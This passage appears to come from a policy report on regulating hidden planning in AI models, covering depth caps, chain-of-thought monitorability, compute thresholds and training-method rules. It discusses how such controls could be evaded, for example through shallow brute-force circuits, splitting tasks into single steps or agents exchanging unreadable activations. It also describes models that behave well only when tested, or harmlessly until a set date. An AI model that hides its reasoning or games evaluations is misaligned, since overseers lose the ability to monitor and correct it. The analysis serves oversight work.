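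The clause has to name the method for calculating depth, because different methods use different scales. Redwood Research allows a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit values, so one gate can replace several simpler ones. It calculates a depth of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, less than half of the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated. A regulator could avoid confusion by stating the cap as a multiple of the depth of a well-known open model.

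A national cap would also need to leave room for ordinary progress. Redwood Research found no open chain-of-thought model with a depth above 17,000, and estimates from past trends that depth will grow by a factor of about 1.22 a year. A cap of 34,000, twice that depth, would allow the deepest model more than three years of growth at that rate. The version of the example model with 1,000 latent steps would still exceed the cap by a factor of about 150. Few proposed limits on AI have such a wide gap between normal practice and what they are meant to stop.

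The cap should apply to the model as the hospital runs it, not only as the developer trained it. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* discusses why this matters for looped models. A developer can't add layers to an ordinary model after training, but can train a looped model with few loops and then raise the number, perhaps with a little fine-tuning.

The cap is a weak substitute for a ban on search, though, because a circuit could solve the grid by brute force at very little depth. It could try all 4,096 six-move sequences in parallel, simulating six moves one after another, and then pick a winner in 12 rounds of pairwise comparison. Under Redwood's rules, the depth could even be 1, because the puzzle fits into one 32-bit value and a single gate could return the correct move. The wall layout takes 24 of those bits, and the exit and the piece take four each.

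Although no real network works like that gate, the example shows that depth is a property of the function a network computes, whatever algorithm it uses. A breadth-first search and a giant lookup table that give the same answers have the same depth by definition.

Networks of modest depth can also learn to look ahead. The chess network in which researchers found look-ahead has only 15 layers. Gemma 3 27B, which plans some of its rhymes, is an ordinary transformer that most workable caps on depth would allow. A regulator could set the cap low enough that no permitted network could search, but nobody knows how low that is, and such a cap may well rule out every useful language model.

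The cap also doesn't limit search that the model writes out, because it is meant to move long plans to where people can read them. The depth figure doesn't measure whether people can follow those plans, however. Redwood Research suspects that the drafts of text diffusion models will be harder to follow than an ordinary chain of thought, even though both count as readable.

Some memory-sharing designs, which let a model store activations and feed them into later computations, weaken the bound or remove it altogether.

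The measure occasionally flags something harmless, too. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeatedly rescales groups of 16 numbers inside each of its 61 layers. These calculations involve no learned weights and could not hide a plan, but they add 12,200 to the longest path. Redwood Research calls this a flaw in its definition and thinks a developer could easily justify an exception. That is probably true in this case, but each exception requires somebody's judgement, which the cap was supposed to make unnecessary.

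Redwood would apply its measure only to general-purpose models, so a model that can only schedule might fall outside a cap based on that measure. For the hospital, a depth cap makes sense if the worry is that the model might deliberate at length without leaving any trace, but it gives almost no protection against any internal comparison of timetables.

### The Astra episode

Opaque depth became a news story on September 1, 2026, when The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* that a new technique would make OpenAI's forthcoming model reveal less of its thinking. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, says the technique was "recurrent depth", another name for looping, and notes that the claim came from an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development.

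The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reports other reactions. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. They expected other companies to copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow their models' reasoning.

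The red line was weaker in writing. In January, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) had recommended that developers prefer architectures that need written steps for long reasoning. The brief came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI helped to found. But it made this recommendation "all else equal" and said that other considerations could override its recommendations. A developer could therefore use looping for efficiency and still claim to have followed the brief.

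OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied publicly that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a 2023 model. If OpenAI counts depth in the usual way, Astra can't be taking 1,000 latent steps, because that would make it hundreds of times deeper than GPT-4. As Hashim points out, Pachocki didn't deny that Astra used recurrence, and OpenAI referred requests for more detail to the same post.

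Outsiders could verify very little of this. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture, so Pachocki was comparing one undisclosed number with another, and the post didn't explain how the company counts depth. The statement is also compatible with a substantial increase in depth. Redwood Research considers it plausible that OpenAI's best models before Astra were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. At the usual rate of growth, an increase of that size would take three to six years.

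Testing the model's behaviour couldn't settle the matter either, because Astra's progress on mathematics without written working is what one would expect from either a deeper model or a better one. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) examines whether looping hides a model's reasoning, and in a related article Raschka argues that reusing layers does not by itself suppress the chain of thought. Looping adds computation before the next token, as ordinary layers do and as making a model larger would.

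In the discussion of *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, one participant agrees that a looped model is no more worrying than an ordinary model of the same depth, but is still more concerned about looping because it makes increasing depth further so easy. Both points seem right, and together they favour limiting depth rather than looping. A ban on loops would forbid a 15-layer model that runs its layers four times, but allow a 60-layer model that does just as much computation without writing it out.

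Pachocki also said that chains of thought were becoming harder to monitor for reasons unrelated to architecture. The full statement, quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, describes the technique as fragile. OpenAI's November study of unwritten reasoning, which Pachocki co-wrote, only partly supports the September statement, because it found that both architecture and how well a model predicts text matter. The study's summary doesn't name the architectural changes or give a depth for Astra.

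### What developers could disclose

An independently checked depth figure would have resolved much of the September argument. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (September 10, 2026) proposes that companies work with third parties on verified reports of depth. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including research prototypes that the company uses only internally. Prototypes matter because a company can abandon a design much more easily before building its main product on it.

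Developers guard their architectures closely, but the verifier might not need to see them. Redwood Research suggests that interviews with employees might be enough, if employees could also report false answers to the verifier. The company would publish its method of calculation and apply it to open models too, so readers could compare the results. This is weaker than an inspection because it relies on somebody being willing to speak up, but it would be much better than a social media post.

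The proposal also asks companies to describe how their AI agents communicate. If a thousand agents exchange activations instead of text, they can do a huge amount of unreadable work together even when the longest chain of steps is fairly short. Redwood Research suggests separately measuring the total computation that models perform together without readable text between them.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which Pachocki co-wrote, had asked developers to evaluate and report how well people can monitor their models. Constantin (2026) points this out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* and adds that, under the European Union's voluntary code of practice, such a report becomes a filing to the EU's AI Office. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already disclose and found that none covers all four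 indicators it recommends. The indicators measure the quality of the written reasoning and how much it helps a monitor, so they would complement a depth figure.

### Committing to a design or to a result

Researchers who want firmer commitments from developers disagree about what developers should commit to. Some favour a commitment about outcomes: developers would use a model only if its overseers could still catch it misbehaving, using whatever tools they had. Others want developers to commit to limits on architecture, such as staying below a certain depth or not training latent reasoning models.

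The best argument for an outcome commitment is that hidden reasoning is dangerous mainly because it helps a model conceal what it is doing, so a rule should test whether the model can conceal it. Such a test will detect a loss of monitorability whatever the cause, even if models that stay within a depth cap become harder to monitor only because they predict text better. The rule would also let a developer adopt latent reasoning once interpretability was good enough to replace reading the model's written reasoning. People who doubt that latent reasoning is harmful could accept the rule too, since they expect their models to pass.

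Supporters of an architecture commitment reply that test results arrive too late. By the time anyone can test a model, the company has spent heavily on it and wants to release it. Its staff will then argue about whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities and whether the test resembled real use, and in a doubtful case they will be under pressure to release the model. If the model fails because of its architecture, the company has to train another one, which few companies would do willingly. A company can follow an architecture rule at the design stage, when changing the design costs little.

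They also worry that the harm could build up slowly. Suppose a latent design makes hidden reasoning improve a little faster with each generation of models. The first model might pass every test, and by the time the trend was obvious, the company would have organised its research around the design. Tests also cover only the kinds of misbehaviour their designers thought of, while a readable chain of thought sometimes reveals problems nobody was looking for.

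The argument about timing seems stronger for a rule that a court or regulator has to enforce. A developer needs to know before training what the law forbids, which is possible with a depth cap but not with an outcome test. The drawback is that the cap will miss every decline in monitoring caused by something other than depth.

The two kinds of commitment can also be combined. Redwood Research wants each company to publish a policy that says which architectures it considers risky, with depth as the default measure, and what evidence would show that such an architecture doesn't make a model harder to monitor. In legal terms, this is a rebuttable presumption, because the design triggers the concern and the developer can then try to disprove it with test results. The Frontier Model Forum's brief has a similar structure, because it favours written reasoning only until interpretability methods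 offer comparable insight.

### The cost of keeping reasoning readable

A developer may refuse any of these commitments if its rivals don't make them too. Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), call the extra cost of keeping a model monitorable the "monitorability tax". They argue that the amount of coordination needed depends on how large this tax is compared with the benefit to society.

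If keeping models' reasoning readable puts developers at only a small disadvantage, companies could agree among themselves to do it. If the disadvantage is larger, a government could require it of all sufficiently advanced models. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, an informal account by one of the IAPS report's authors, adds that governments could refuse to buy models that fall short. If a national rule would just drive development abroad or give foreign companies an advantage, countries would need an international agreement. The author thinks this would be difficult but possible if the United States and China both came to see monitoring as in their interest.

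Nobody knows how much efficiency a company gives up by keeping to written reasoning. When the IAPS team informally asked some technical AI safety researchers, the median answer was that latent reasoning would be ten times as efficient by the time AI reaches roughly human-level general ability, though the answers varied enormously. At that rate, a company that kept to written reasoning would spend $10 million to match what a rival got for $1 million. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* guesses that latent reasoning will probably win out if its advantage is more than about threefold. These are guesses about a technology that hardly anyone had built at scale, so they are weak evidence, but they suggest that voluntary promises may not last.

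Delaney and colleagues recommend some steps that would be worth taking however large the tax turns out to be. Developers would publish evaluations of how well people can monitor their models, governments would build the means to verify compliance before they need them, and outside researchers would look for ways to monitor and control the architectures that might replace today's.

A rule that doesn't last could itself cause harm. If governments restrict latent reasoning for a few years and then abandon the rule, companies could suddenly put large amounts of computing power into the newly permitted designs, and capabilities could jump. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* takes this risk seriously and is undecided, but leans toward preserving written reasoning because a few more years of insight into how models think would be valuable. If the rule is a numerical cap, legislators have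 an option besides keeping it or scrapping it. They could raise the permitted depth by a fixed percentage each year and stop if monitoring got worse.

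## Compute thresholds and rules on training methods

A developer can estimate the computation needed to train a model before training starts, just as it can calculate the model's depth from its design. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States already use this figure to decide which models need extra oversight. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), above which legal duties apply. If learned planning appeared only above some amount of compute, a compute limit could replace the hospital's clause against internal search, and inspectors would not have to decode the model's weights.

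### Counting the operations

When a language model processes a token in training, it uses each weight in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much work again, which makes about six operations per weight per token. For a model with P weights (also called parameters) and D training tokens, the total is

C ≈ 6 × P × D.

A model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

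6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

This is below the EU's threshold of 10^25, which the same model would cross after about 24 trillion tokens. The formula assumes that every token uses every weight. In many recent models each token uses only some of the weights, so P should include only those.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) also allow a count based on hardware, in which the developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually reach. An Nvidia H100 chip peaks at 989 trillion operations a second. Ten thousand H100s running at half that speed would train the example model in about 15 days, reach the EU's threshold in about 23 days and reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 234 days.

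The total also depends on what the developer has to include. The Commission counts fine-tuning and the generation of private training data, even data the developer throws away. If a model writes 100 practice answers and the developer trains on the best ten, all 100 count. The Commission doesn't count safety testing, failed experiments, or training a separate "reward model" to score answers.

The Commission also doesn't count the compute used to train any larger model that the new one learns to copy. A developer could use 10^26 operations to train a model that plans well, then use 10^24 to train a small model on its answers. The developer would report only the 10^24 plus the operations used to generate the answers for the small model.

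Compute estimates may be off by up to 30%. A developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 operations may have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. This error is small compared with the differences between the results of planning probes. The developer also has to document its method and assumptions.

### What the thresholds trigger

Regulators like compute because it is a single number that developers know early. A company has to reserve chips before a large training run, so the Commission expects it to estimate the run's total compute before the run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the company has two weeks to notify the Commission. An auditor can also check the reported figure against chip purchase records, cloud bills and training logs.

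| Law | Threshold | Status | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents; the largest developers also publish a safety framework |
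| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Adopted, takes effect in January 2027 | Large developers publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours |

The EU presumes that a model above its compute threshold has "high-impact capabilities", but the developer can try to rebut this. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold that has equivalent capabilities or impact. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

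California imposes lighter duties. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the transparency report covers facts such as a model's release date, its intended uses and the kinds of output it supports. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, legislators narrowed the bill to address opposition, including by raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

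The EU amended its AI Act in 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, describes the amendment as a response to practical problems such as missing technical standards. Euronews (2025) reported that CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, had complained that the proposed amendment did not raise the "outdated compute threshold".

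None of these three laws forbids any particular computation inside a model. If the developer meets the duties, a model trained with 10^26 operations is allowed to compare a thousand plans before each answer. The duties normally don't apply to a model trained with 10^24 operations, however it works.

### How well compute tracks planning

Models trained with more compute tend to be larger and to face more varied tasks, and both seem to make planning more likely. Compute is therefore a reasonable basis for deciding which models to inspect first.

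But planning doesn't require much compute. The Sokoban network plans with only 1.29 million weights. If training it took ten billion passes at a billion operations each, both generous guesses, the total would be 10^19 operations, a millionth of the EU's threshold. One H100 running at half its peak speed could do that in under six hours. A threshold low enough to cover this network would also cover student projects.

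Compute is also a poor guide to which larger models plan. In the couplet experiments, patching revealed a planned rhyme in Gemma-3-27B but not in the other models, which included a Llama 3 model from Meta with 70 billion weights. Google trained Gemma-3-27B on about 14 trillion tokens, which gives 2.3 × 10^24 operations. Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives the 6.3 × 10^24 operations in the example above. Gemma therefore took about a third as much compute as the Llama model, and neither reaches any of the three thresholds. The Llama model may have planned in ways the test missed, but a threshold between the two would have exempted the only one shown to plan.

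A compute threshold also applies equally to all kinds of model. A medical image classifier trained with 10^25 operations might have little use for planning, whereas a much smaller scheduling agent might rely on it.

### Why the right threshold keeps moving

Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts many models and tests on a common scale and estimates that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 10^25 in 15 months.

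On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the initial training on text, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum discussion. One participant points out that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

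California's threshold alone would therefore miss many capable models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the threshold would exclude DeepSeek's latest models, although they were far more vulnerable to hijacking than similar American models in US government tests. From 2027, California's technology department must write an annual report that can inform changes to the thresholds.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company has recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers since June 2026, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expects this threshold to cover more Claude models and says it may burden Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company thinks it trains more efficiently. A company that argues for a rule against its own interest usually deserves some weight, though one of Anthropic's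 size can also afford compliance better than a small rival.

In 2025, the experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* raised the opposite problem, warning that hundreds of models might exceed the 10^25 threshold within a few years. They had written the chapter for only about five to fifteen companies, because the AI Act's definition of systemic risk concerns the most advanced models. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, give developers a quick way to contest it, and consider criteria based on capability.

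These complaints conflict because a threshold can serve two purposes. It has to rise as developers spend more on training if it is meant to identify the most advanced models at any given time, but fall as training becomes more efficient if it is meant to identify every model with a given capability. A substitute for a ban on planning has the second purpose, since a plan that was dangerous in 2026 would still be dangerous in 2029.

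If a regulator set the threshold at 10^25 and divided it by six every year, it would fall to about 4.6 × 10^22 after three years. The annex to the Commission's guidelines estimates the compute used to train eight small models, most of them with between 600 million and 2.6 billion weights. The lowest figure is 7.5 × 10^22, so the new threshold would cover all eight. Ho and colleagues measured general capability, not planning, so a threshold aimed at planning might need to fall faster or more slowly. Either way, a rule meant for a few large companies could soon apply to thousands of developers.

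Developers have also considered setting a minimum for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed in November 2026 that companies agree not to go below certain levels of loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. This limit would account for more efficient training methods, which lower the loss even if compute stays the same. It also seems more relevant than compute to hidden planning, since models that predict text better can do more reasoning without writing it down.

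Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining, though. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which may carry its own risks.

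### A ban on long-term planning agents

Cohen and colleagues propose the ban closest to the hospital's clause. They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan over another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long period. They worry most about an agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximize a reward far into the future, since it might secure more reward by stopping people from interfering.

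They would ban only "dangerously capable" agents of this kind, and they would judge capability by the resources used in training instead of by safety tests. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* quotes them as saying that a system should count as dangerously capable if its developer used enough resources for it to "potentially exhibit those dangerous capabilities". A regulator could therefore prohibit an agent without catching it doing anything wrong or finding a plan in its activations.

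Enforcement would rely on mandatory reporting and production controls. Developers would tell a regulator about resources that could be used to build a prohibited agent, such as large amounts of computing power and powerful pretrained models, which could become agents with comparatively little further training. The reports would include details such as a model's training data and objective, but not its weights. The regulator could then investigate and stop unlawful projects before developers finished the agent.

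This scheme is much easier to enforce than the hospital's clause. A developer knows what objective it trained on and how much compute it used, so it doesn't have to interpret the finished network. But the word "designed" leaves the same gap as the sample design duty, because it may not cover a model that learned to plan without anyone intending it.

Cohen and colleagues also don't say what amount of resources is sufficient, and *AI Agents Should be Regulated* notes that training compute is the only specific criterion they suggest. In 2024 a regulator could perhaps have set a threshold well above existing models' levels. Developers have since made reinforcement learning a routine part of training language models, so a regulator who adopted the ban now would have to decide whether some existing products were already illegal.

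Rising efficiency weakens production controls too. backslashN argues that Anthropic's disclosure is bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters of chips, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough. Another participant replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, and guesses that the strongest models still need at least 10^26 operations. Even if that guess is right for now, a sixfold efficiency gain each year would leave regulators little time.

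### Planning that happens after training

Takayuki Osogami's *AI Agents Should be Regulated* objects that training compute leaves out the planning an agent does while it runs. To see how large this omission can be, suppose the hospital's scheduling model has 70 billion weights, took 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train, and needs 1,000 tokens to write a timetable. Running the model takes about two operations per weight per token, so one timetable takes about 1.4 × 10^14 operations.

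If software has the model generate 10,000 timetables and keeps the best, the compute per decision rises ten-thousandfold, to 1.4 × 10^18 operations, and the schedule may be much better. The training compute doesn't change. About 4.5 million such decisions would use as much compute as the training did.

A regulator could also limit compute at run time, but Osogami doubts that this would work for advanced agents. One run is hard to separate from the next, because an agent can store a result and use it in a later calculation. Several people can run copies of the same agent without knowing about each other, and the chance that one copy finds a dangerous loophole increases with the number of copies.

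An agent can also train itself to produce in one step what it previously had to search for. It then needs almost no computation at run time.

Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take before a person intervenes. If experience shows that all sequences of up to 49 actions carry very low risk, the regulator could allow 50. Developers would submit a list of permitted actions, the proposed limit and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. Osogami would keep training compute as part of a wider system of rules.

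One weakness of this rule is that the developer chooses what counts as an action. "Move one operation" and "rearrange tomorrow's entire schedule" could each count as one action. The safety evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the same paper warns that an agent might behave harmlessly until a set date. Thousands of safe sequences of 49 actions would not reveal such an agent if they were all run before that date.

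### Limits on reinforcement learning over long tasks

A rule on training methods could target the practice that worries Cohen and colleagues more directly than a compute threshold could. For example, the hospital's contract might include the clause "The developer has not trained the model by reinforcement learning on tasks of more than 100 actions."

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and receives a score, and training makes the choices that led to good scores more likely. In a long task, the score may come hundreds of actions after the choice that determined it. Training then favours a model that takes distant consequences into account, and planning is one way to do that.

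This clause gives fair notice, since the developer chooses its own training method and can read the limit beforehand. Its main weakness is the definition of a long task. Suppose the developer trained the scheduling agent on simulated hospital days, and one simulated day took the agent 300 actions. The developer could measure its length in several ways:

| Measure | Length of one simulated day | How a developer might get under a limit |
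|---|---|---|
| Actions | 300 | Combine several actions into one command |
| Tokens | 60,000 | Train the agent to write less |
| Clock time | 8 minutes | Use faster chips |
| Time a skilled person would need | 4 hours | Dispute the estimate |

The time a person needs to complete a task is the hardest measure to manipulate with software. But a one-hour limit would allow the training that produced the Sokoban network, the best-documented case of learned planning, because a person can solve many Sokoban levels in minutes. A limit of 100 actions might not help either, because the network's plans were already readable about 50 steps ahead.

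A drafter could regulate the discount factor instead. Many reinforcement learning programs multiply a reward that arrives t steps later by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A reward 50 steps away counts for about 22% of an immediate one if γ is 0.97, and about 0.5% if γ is 0.9. A maximum γ would be a precise rule, and an inspector could check compliance by reading the training code.

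But a developer could get around both kinds of limit by splitting the 300-action hospital day into 300 one-action tasks. It could train a separate model to predict, after each action, how well the day will end, and use that prediction as the score. Each task is then one action long and γ can be zero, yet the scheduling agent still learns to choose actions for their effects hours later. A workable rule would have to cover how the developer produced the scores as well as how long each task lasted.

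### Records of how a model was trained

An inspector can't reliably tell from finished weights which training method produced them, so enforcing a rule on training methods depends on records. The inspector would want the training code, the tasks, the reward calculations, and copies of the model saved before and after each stage. Logs of individual attempts would show how many actions the model took in the longest ones.

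Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a system that could supply part of this. Each company would keep a database with an entry for every job its chips run. The sample entries list the type of work, the chips, the hours of use, the model and the data, such as a mixture of web text or a set of reinforcement learning environments. An inspector could pull out the reinforcement learning jobs, check that the database entries account for all the chip time, and examine a random sample of the tasks.

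Dean and Larsen designed the system to verify that a company has moved compute away from research that makes AI more capable. They argue that the basic version is not robust enough against companies that cheat, and that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. That may be accurate enough to check how a company divides its compute, but not to enforce a ban on a training method. Six percent of a single 10^26 run is 6 × 10^24 operations, nearly enough to train the 70-billion-weight model from scratch. A short course of forbidden training could go undetected even if the error were much smaller.

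The records may also belong to somebody else. The hospital's supplier might have only lightly fine-tuned an open model. It could then truthfully say that it used no reinforcement learning, even if the original developer had used a great deal. The clause would need to cover every earlier version of the model, and some suppliers could not meet it because they had no access to the training records for those versions.

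### Planning learned from imitation and prediction

Even complete records of a model trained without reinforcement learning would not show that the model doesn't plan, because ordinary next-word training can reward preparation for later words. When a model predicts the final word of a couplet, it reuses activations computed at the line break. If it predicts that word badly, training also adjusts the weights that produced those activations. The model can therefore learn to choose a rhyme early if doing so helps it predict later words, even though it is trained only to predict one token at a time.

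The text also contains the results of planning. People plan ahead when they play chess, write proofs or draw up theatre timetables, and a model may predict the next step better if it works out what the author is aiming for, though a large stock of learned habits may be enough. In the theoretical work on graph search, however, written-out examples were enough to teach look-ahead without any reward.

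A developer can also get the effects of a forbidden training method through imitation. Suppose one company trains an agent by reinforcement learning on long tasks and publishes the agent's transcripts, and another company trains a model to predict them. The second company has followed the clause, but its model may have learned much of the first agent's planning. Enforcing a rule that covered this would require tracing the origin of the training data, which is difficult when so much text on the web comes from other models.

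The line between imitation and reinforcement learning is also unclear. Leela's chess network learns partly by predicting which moves a tree search chose in games the program played against itself. Each training step is imitation, but most researchers would call the whole cycle reinforcement learning. The contract would have to specify which description applies. Otherwise, a developer could call the training imitation and sell a network like Leela's, in which researchers have found look-ahead.

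A limit on long-task reinforcement learning could still be worthwhile if regulators mainly fear agents trained to pursue distant rewards. It would rule out one important way of producing such agents while the developer can still choose another training method. It might also make models much less capable, because the three Claude Sonnet models suggest that developers can add a lot of capability after pretraining. A hospital that wants a good scheduling agent may prefer to accept this training and require the developer to report it, including the longest tasks it used and how it scored them.

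## Burden of proof, inspection and liability

US law already bans defeat devices, hidden software functions that weaken a vehicle's emission controls in ordinary driving. Regulators have enforced the ban against a company that went to great lengths to conceal one. A vehicle can pass its official test and still break this rule, and an AI model could do the same under a ban on internal search.

### The ban on defeat devices

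The eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, defines a defeat device mainly by its effect. An "auxiliary emission control device" is any element of a vehicle's design, including software, that senses something such as speed or temperature to change how the emission controls work. It is a defeat device if it makes the controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect to meet. There are exceptions, such as when the device protects the vehicle from damage or when the official driving tests already cover those conditions.

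An inspector therefore doesn't have to find out what the programmer intended. Carmakers also have to disclose auxiliary devices before they can sell a vehicle. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required them to list every such device, state what it sensed and controlled, and explain why it was not a defeat device. An inspector who found an unlisted device could accuse the company of failing to disclose it without first settling what it was for.

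Volkswagen broke the ban anyway in about 590,000 diesel vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's case summary, *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The vehicles' software detected when an official test was running and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

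Laboratory tests could not reveal this, because the cars met the emissions limit in the laboratory. In 2013 a team from West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. After the team published its results in May 2014, California's regulators ran their own tests. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year, and confessed in September 2015 after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its 2016 models.

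*How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) then explained the code. The engine computer compared the distance the car had covered over time with stored curves that matched the official driving cycles, which are public. The researchers worked this out by hand, with the help of technical documents that circulated among car-tuning enthusiasts. They then wrote a program to look for the same pattern in other versions of the software. It analysed 924 versions, in less than two minutes each on average, and found a potential defeat device in 406.

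### Where the comparison fails

Engineers wrote Volkswagen's code, so someone could have disclosed it. Technical documents described it, and its versions were similar enough for a program to recognize them. Anyone with the right instrument could measure the exhaust, so regulators knew something was wrong long before they knew the cause.

Developers do not write the planning that a model learns in training, so a developer required to list every planning routine in its model could honestly list none. If an inspector asked for the algorithm, as the EPA can, the developer could supply the weights but might be unable to explain them. There is also no agreed measure of planning comparable to grams per mile for vehicle emissions.

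Even with written code to analyze, the researchers' program recognized only defeat devices that used stored driving curves. A Fiat 500X contained a simpler device based on a timer, which the program could not detect and the team found by hand. A probe for planning likewise detects only the kinds of planning it was built to recognize, and its builders usually have no technical documents to start from.

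A model that behaves well when it detects signs of a test and worse when it doesn't is a closer counterpart to a defeat device than internal search is. A drafter could copy the definition by effect and forbid developers to supply a model whose safeguards work less well in normal use than under test. An auditor could check this by comparing the model's results on a random sample of the hospital's real cases with its laboratory results, much as the West Virginia team compared road and laboratory emissions. The rule would cover misbehaviour whether it came from planning or habit, and it would allow a harmless comparison of timetables.

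### How a presumption shifts the burden

When evidence is likely to be poor, legislators can decide in advance which side loses if a fact can't be proved. One way is a rebuttable presumption, in which the regulator proves a fact that is easy to check, and the law then treats a fact that is harder to prove as true unless the other side disproves it.

Under the defeat-device rules in the eCFR, if a car emits too much carbon monoxide in tests between 25 and 68 °F, the law treats it as having a defeat device, and the manufacturer cannot dispute this. If it emits too much of certain other pollutants in that range, the law presumes a defeat device, but the manufacturer can offer evidence of another cause. The EPA can also require the manufacturer of a suspicious design to show that the design doesn't unnecessarily weaken the emission controls.

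The EU AI Act also uses a rebuttable presumption. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, which bring extra duties. Under Article 52, the developer can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the European Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply. The developer can at least offer evidence, since evaluators can give the model tasks and compare its results with those of the most advanced models.

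Suppose a legislature adapted this to internal search: "A model with an opaque serial depth above 10,000, or trained with more than 10^25 operations, is presumed to contain learned optimization unless its developer shows otherwise." Four models might fare as follows:

| Model | Presumption applies? | Developer's best argument | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's 60-layer scheduling model, depth 5,160, 6.3 × 10^24 operations | No | None needed | The regulator has to prove search |
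| The same model with every layer run twice, depth 10,320 | Yes | A more careful calculation gives a depth below 10,000 | May succeed |
| A medical image classifier, 2 × 10^25 operations | Yes | The task offers little use for planning, and tests found none | May succeed |
| A leading language model, 10^26 operations | Yes | Probes and interventions found no search | Almost certainly fails |

The developer of the looped model would be arguing about whether the model meets the trigger, rather than whether it searches. A model just over the depth limit might fall outside the rule because somebody found a shallower circuit for the same function, but that would not show whether the function involves planning.

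The image classifier's developer has the best chance of rebutting the presumption itself. The classifier takes no sequence of actions, and the developer could point to this and to tests that found no sign of search. This is evidence that search would be of little use to the classifier, but it doesn't prove that the classifier does no search. A regulator would have to accept that search is probably absent.

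No evidence available today seems good enough to show that the language model does no internal search or planning. A complete account of its algorithm would be enough, but researchers have come close to one only for very small networks. A proof that certain activations never affect the answer would rule out planning only in those activations. Probe results that show no planning are weaker evidence than they seem, because the regulator has good reason to think that such a model plans.

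Courts are usually reluctant to rule against a company merely because most similar products have a fault. A presumption gives that background probability legal force, which is reasonable if the probability is high and the consequence is mild. It is much harder to defend if the consequence is a ban. The developer would then be unable to sell its language model because of something nobody had proved or could disprove. In practice, the statute would cap depth and compute while appearing to let developers rebut the presumption.

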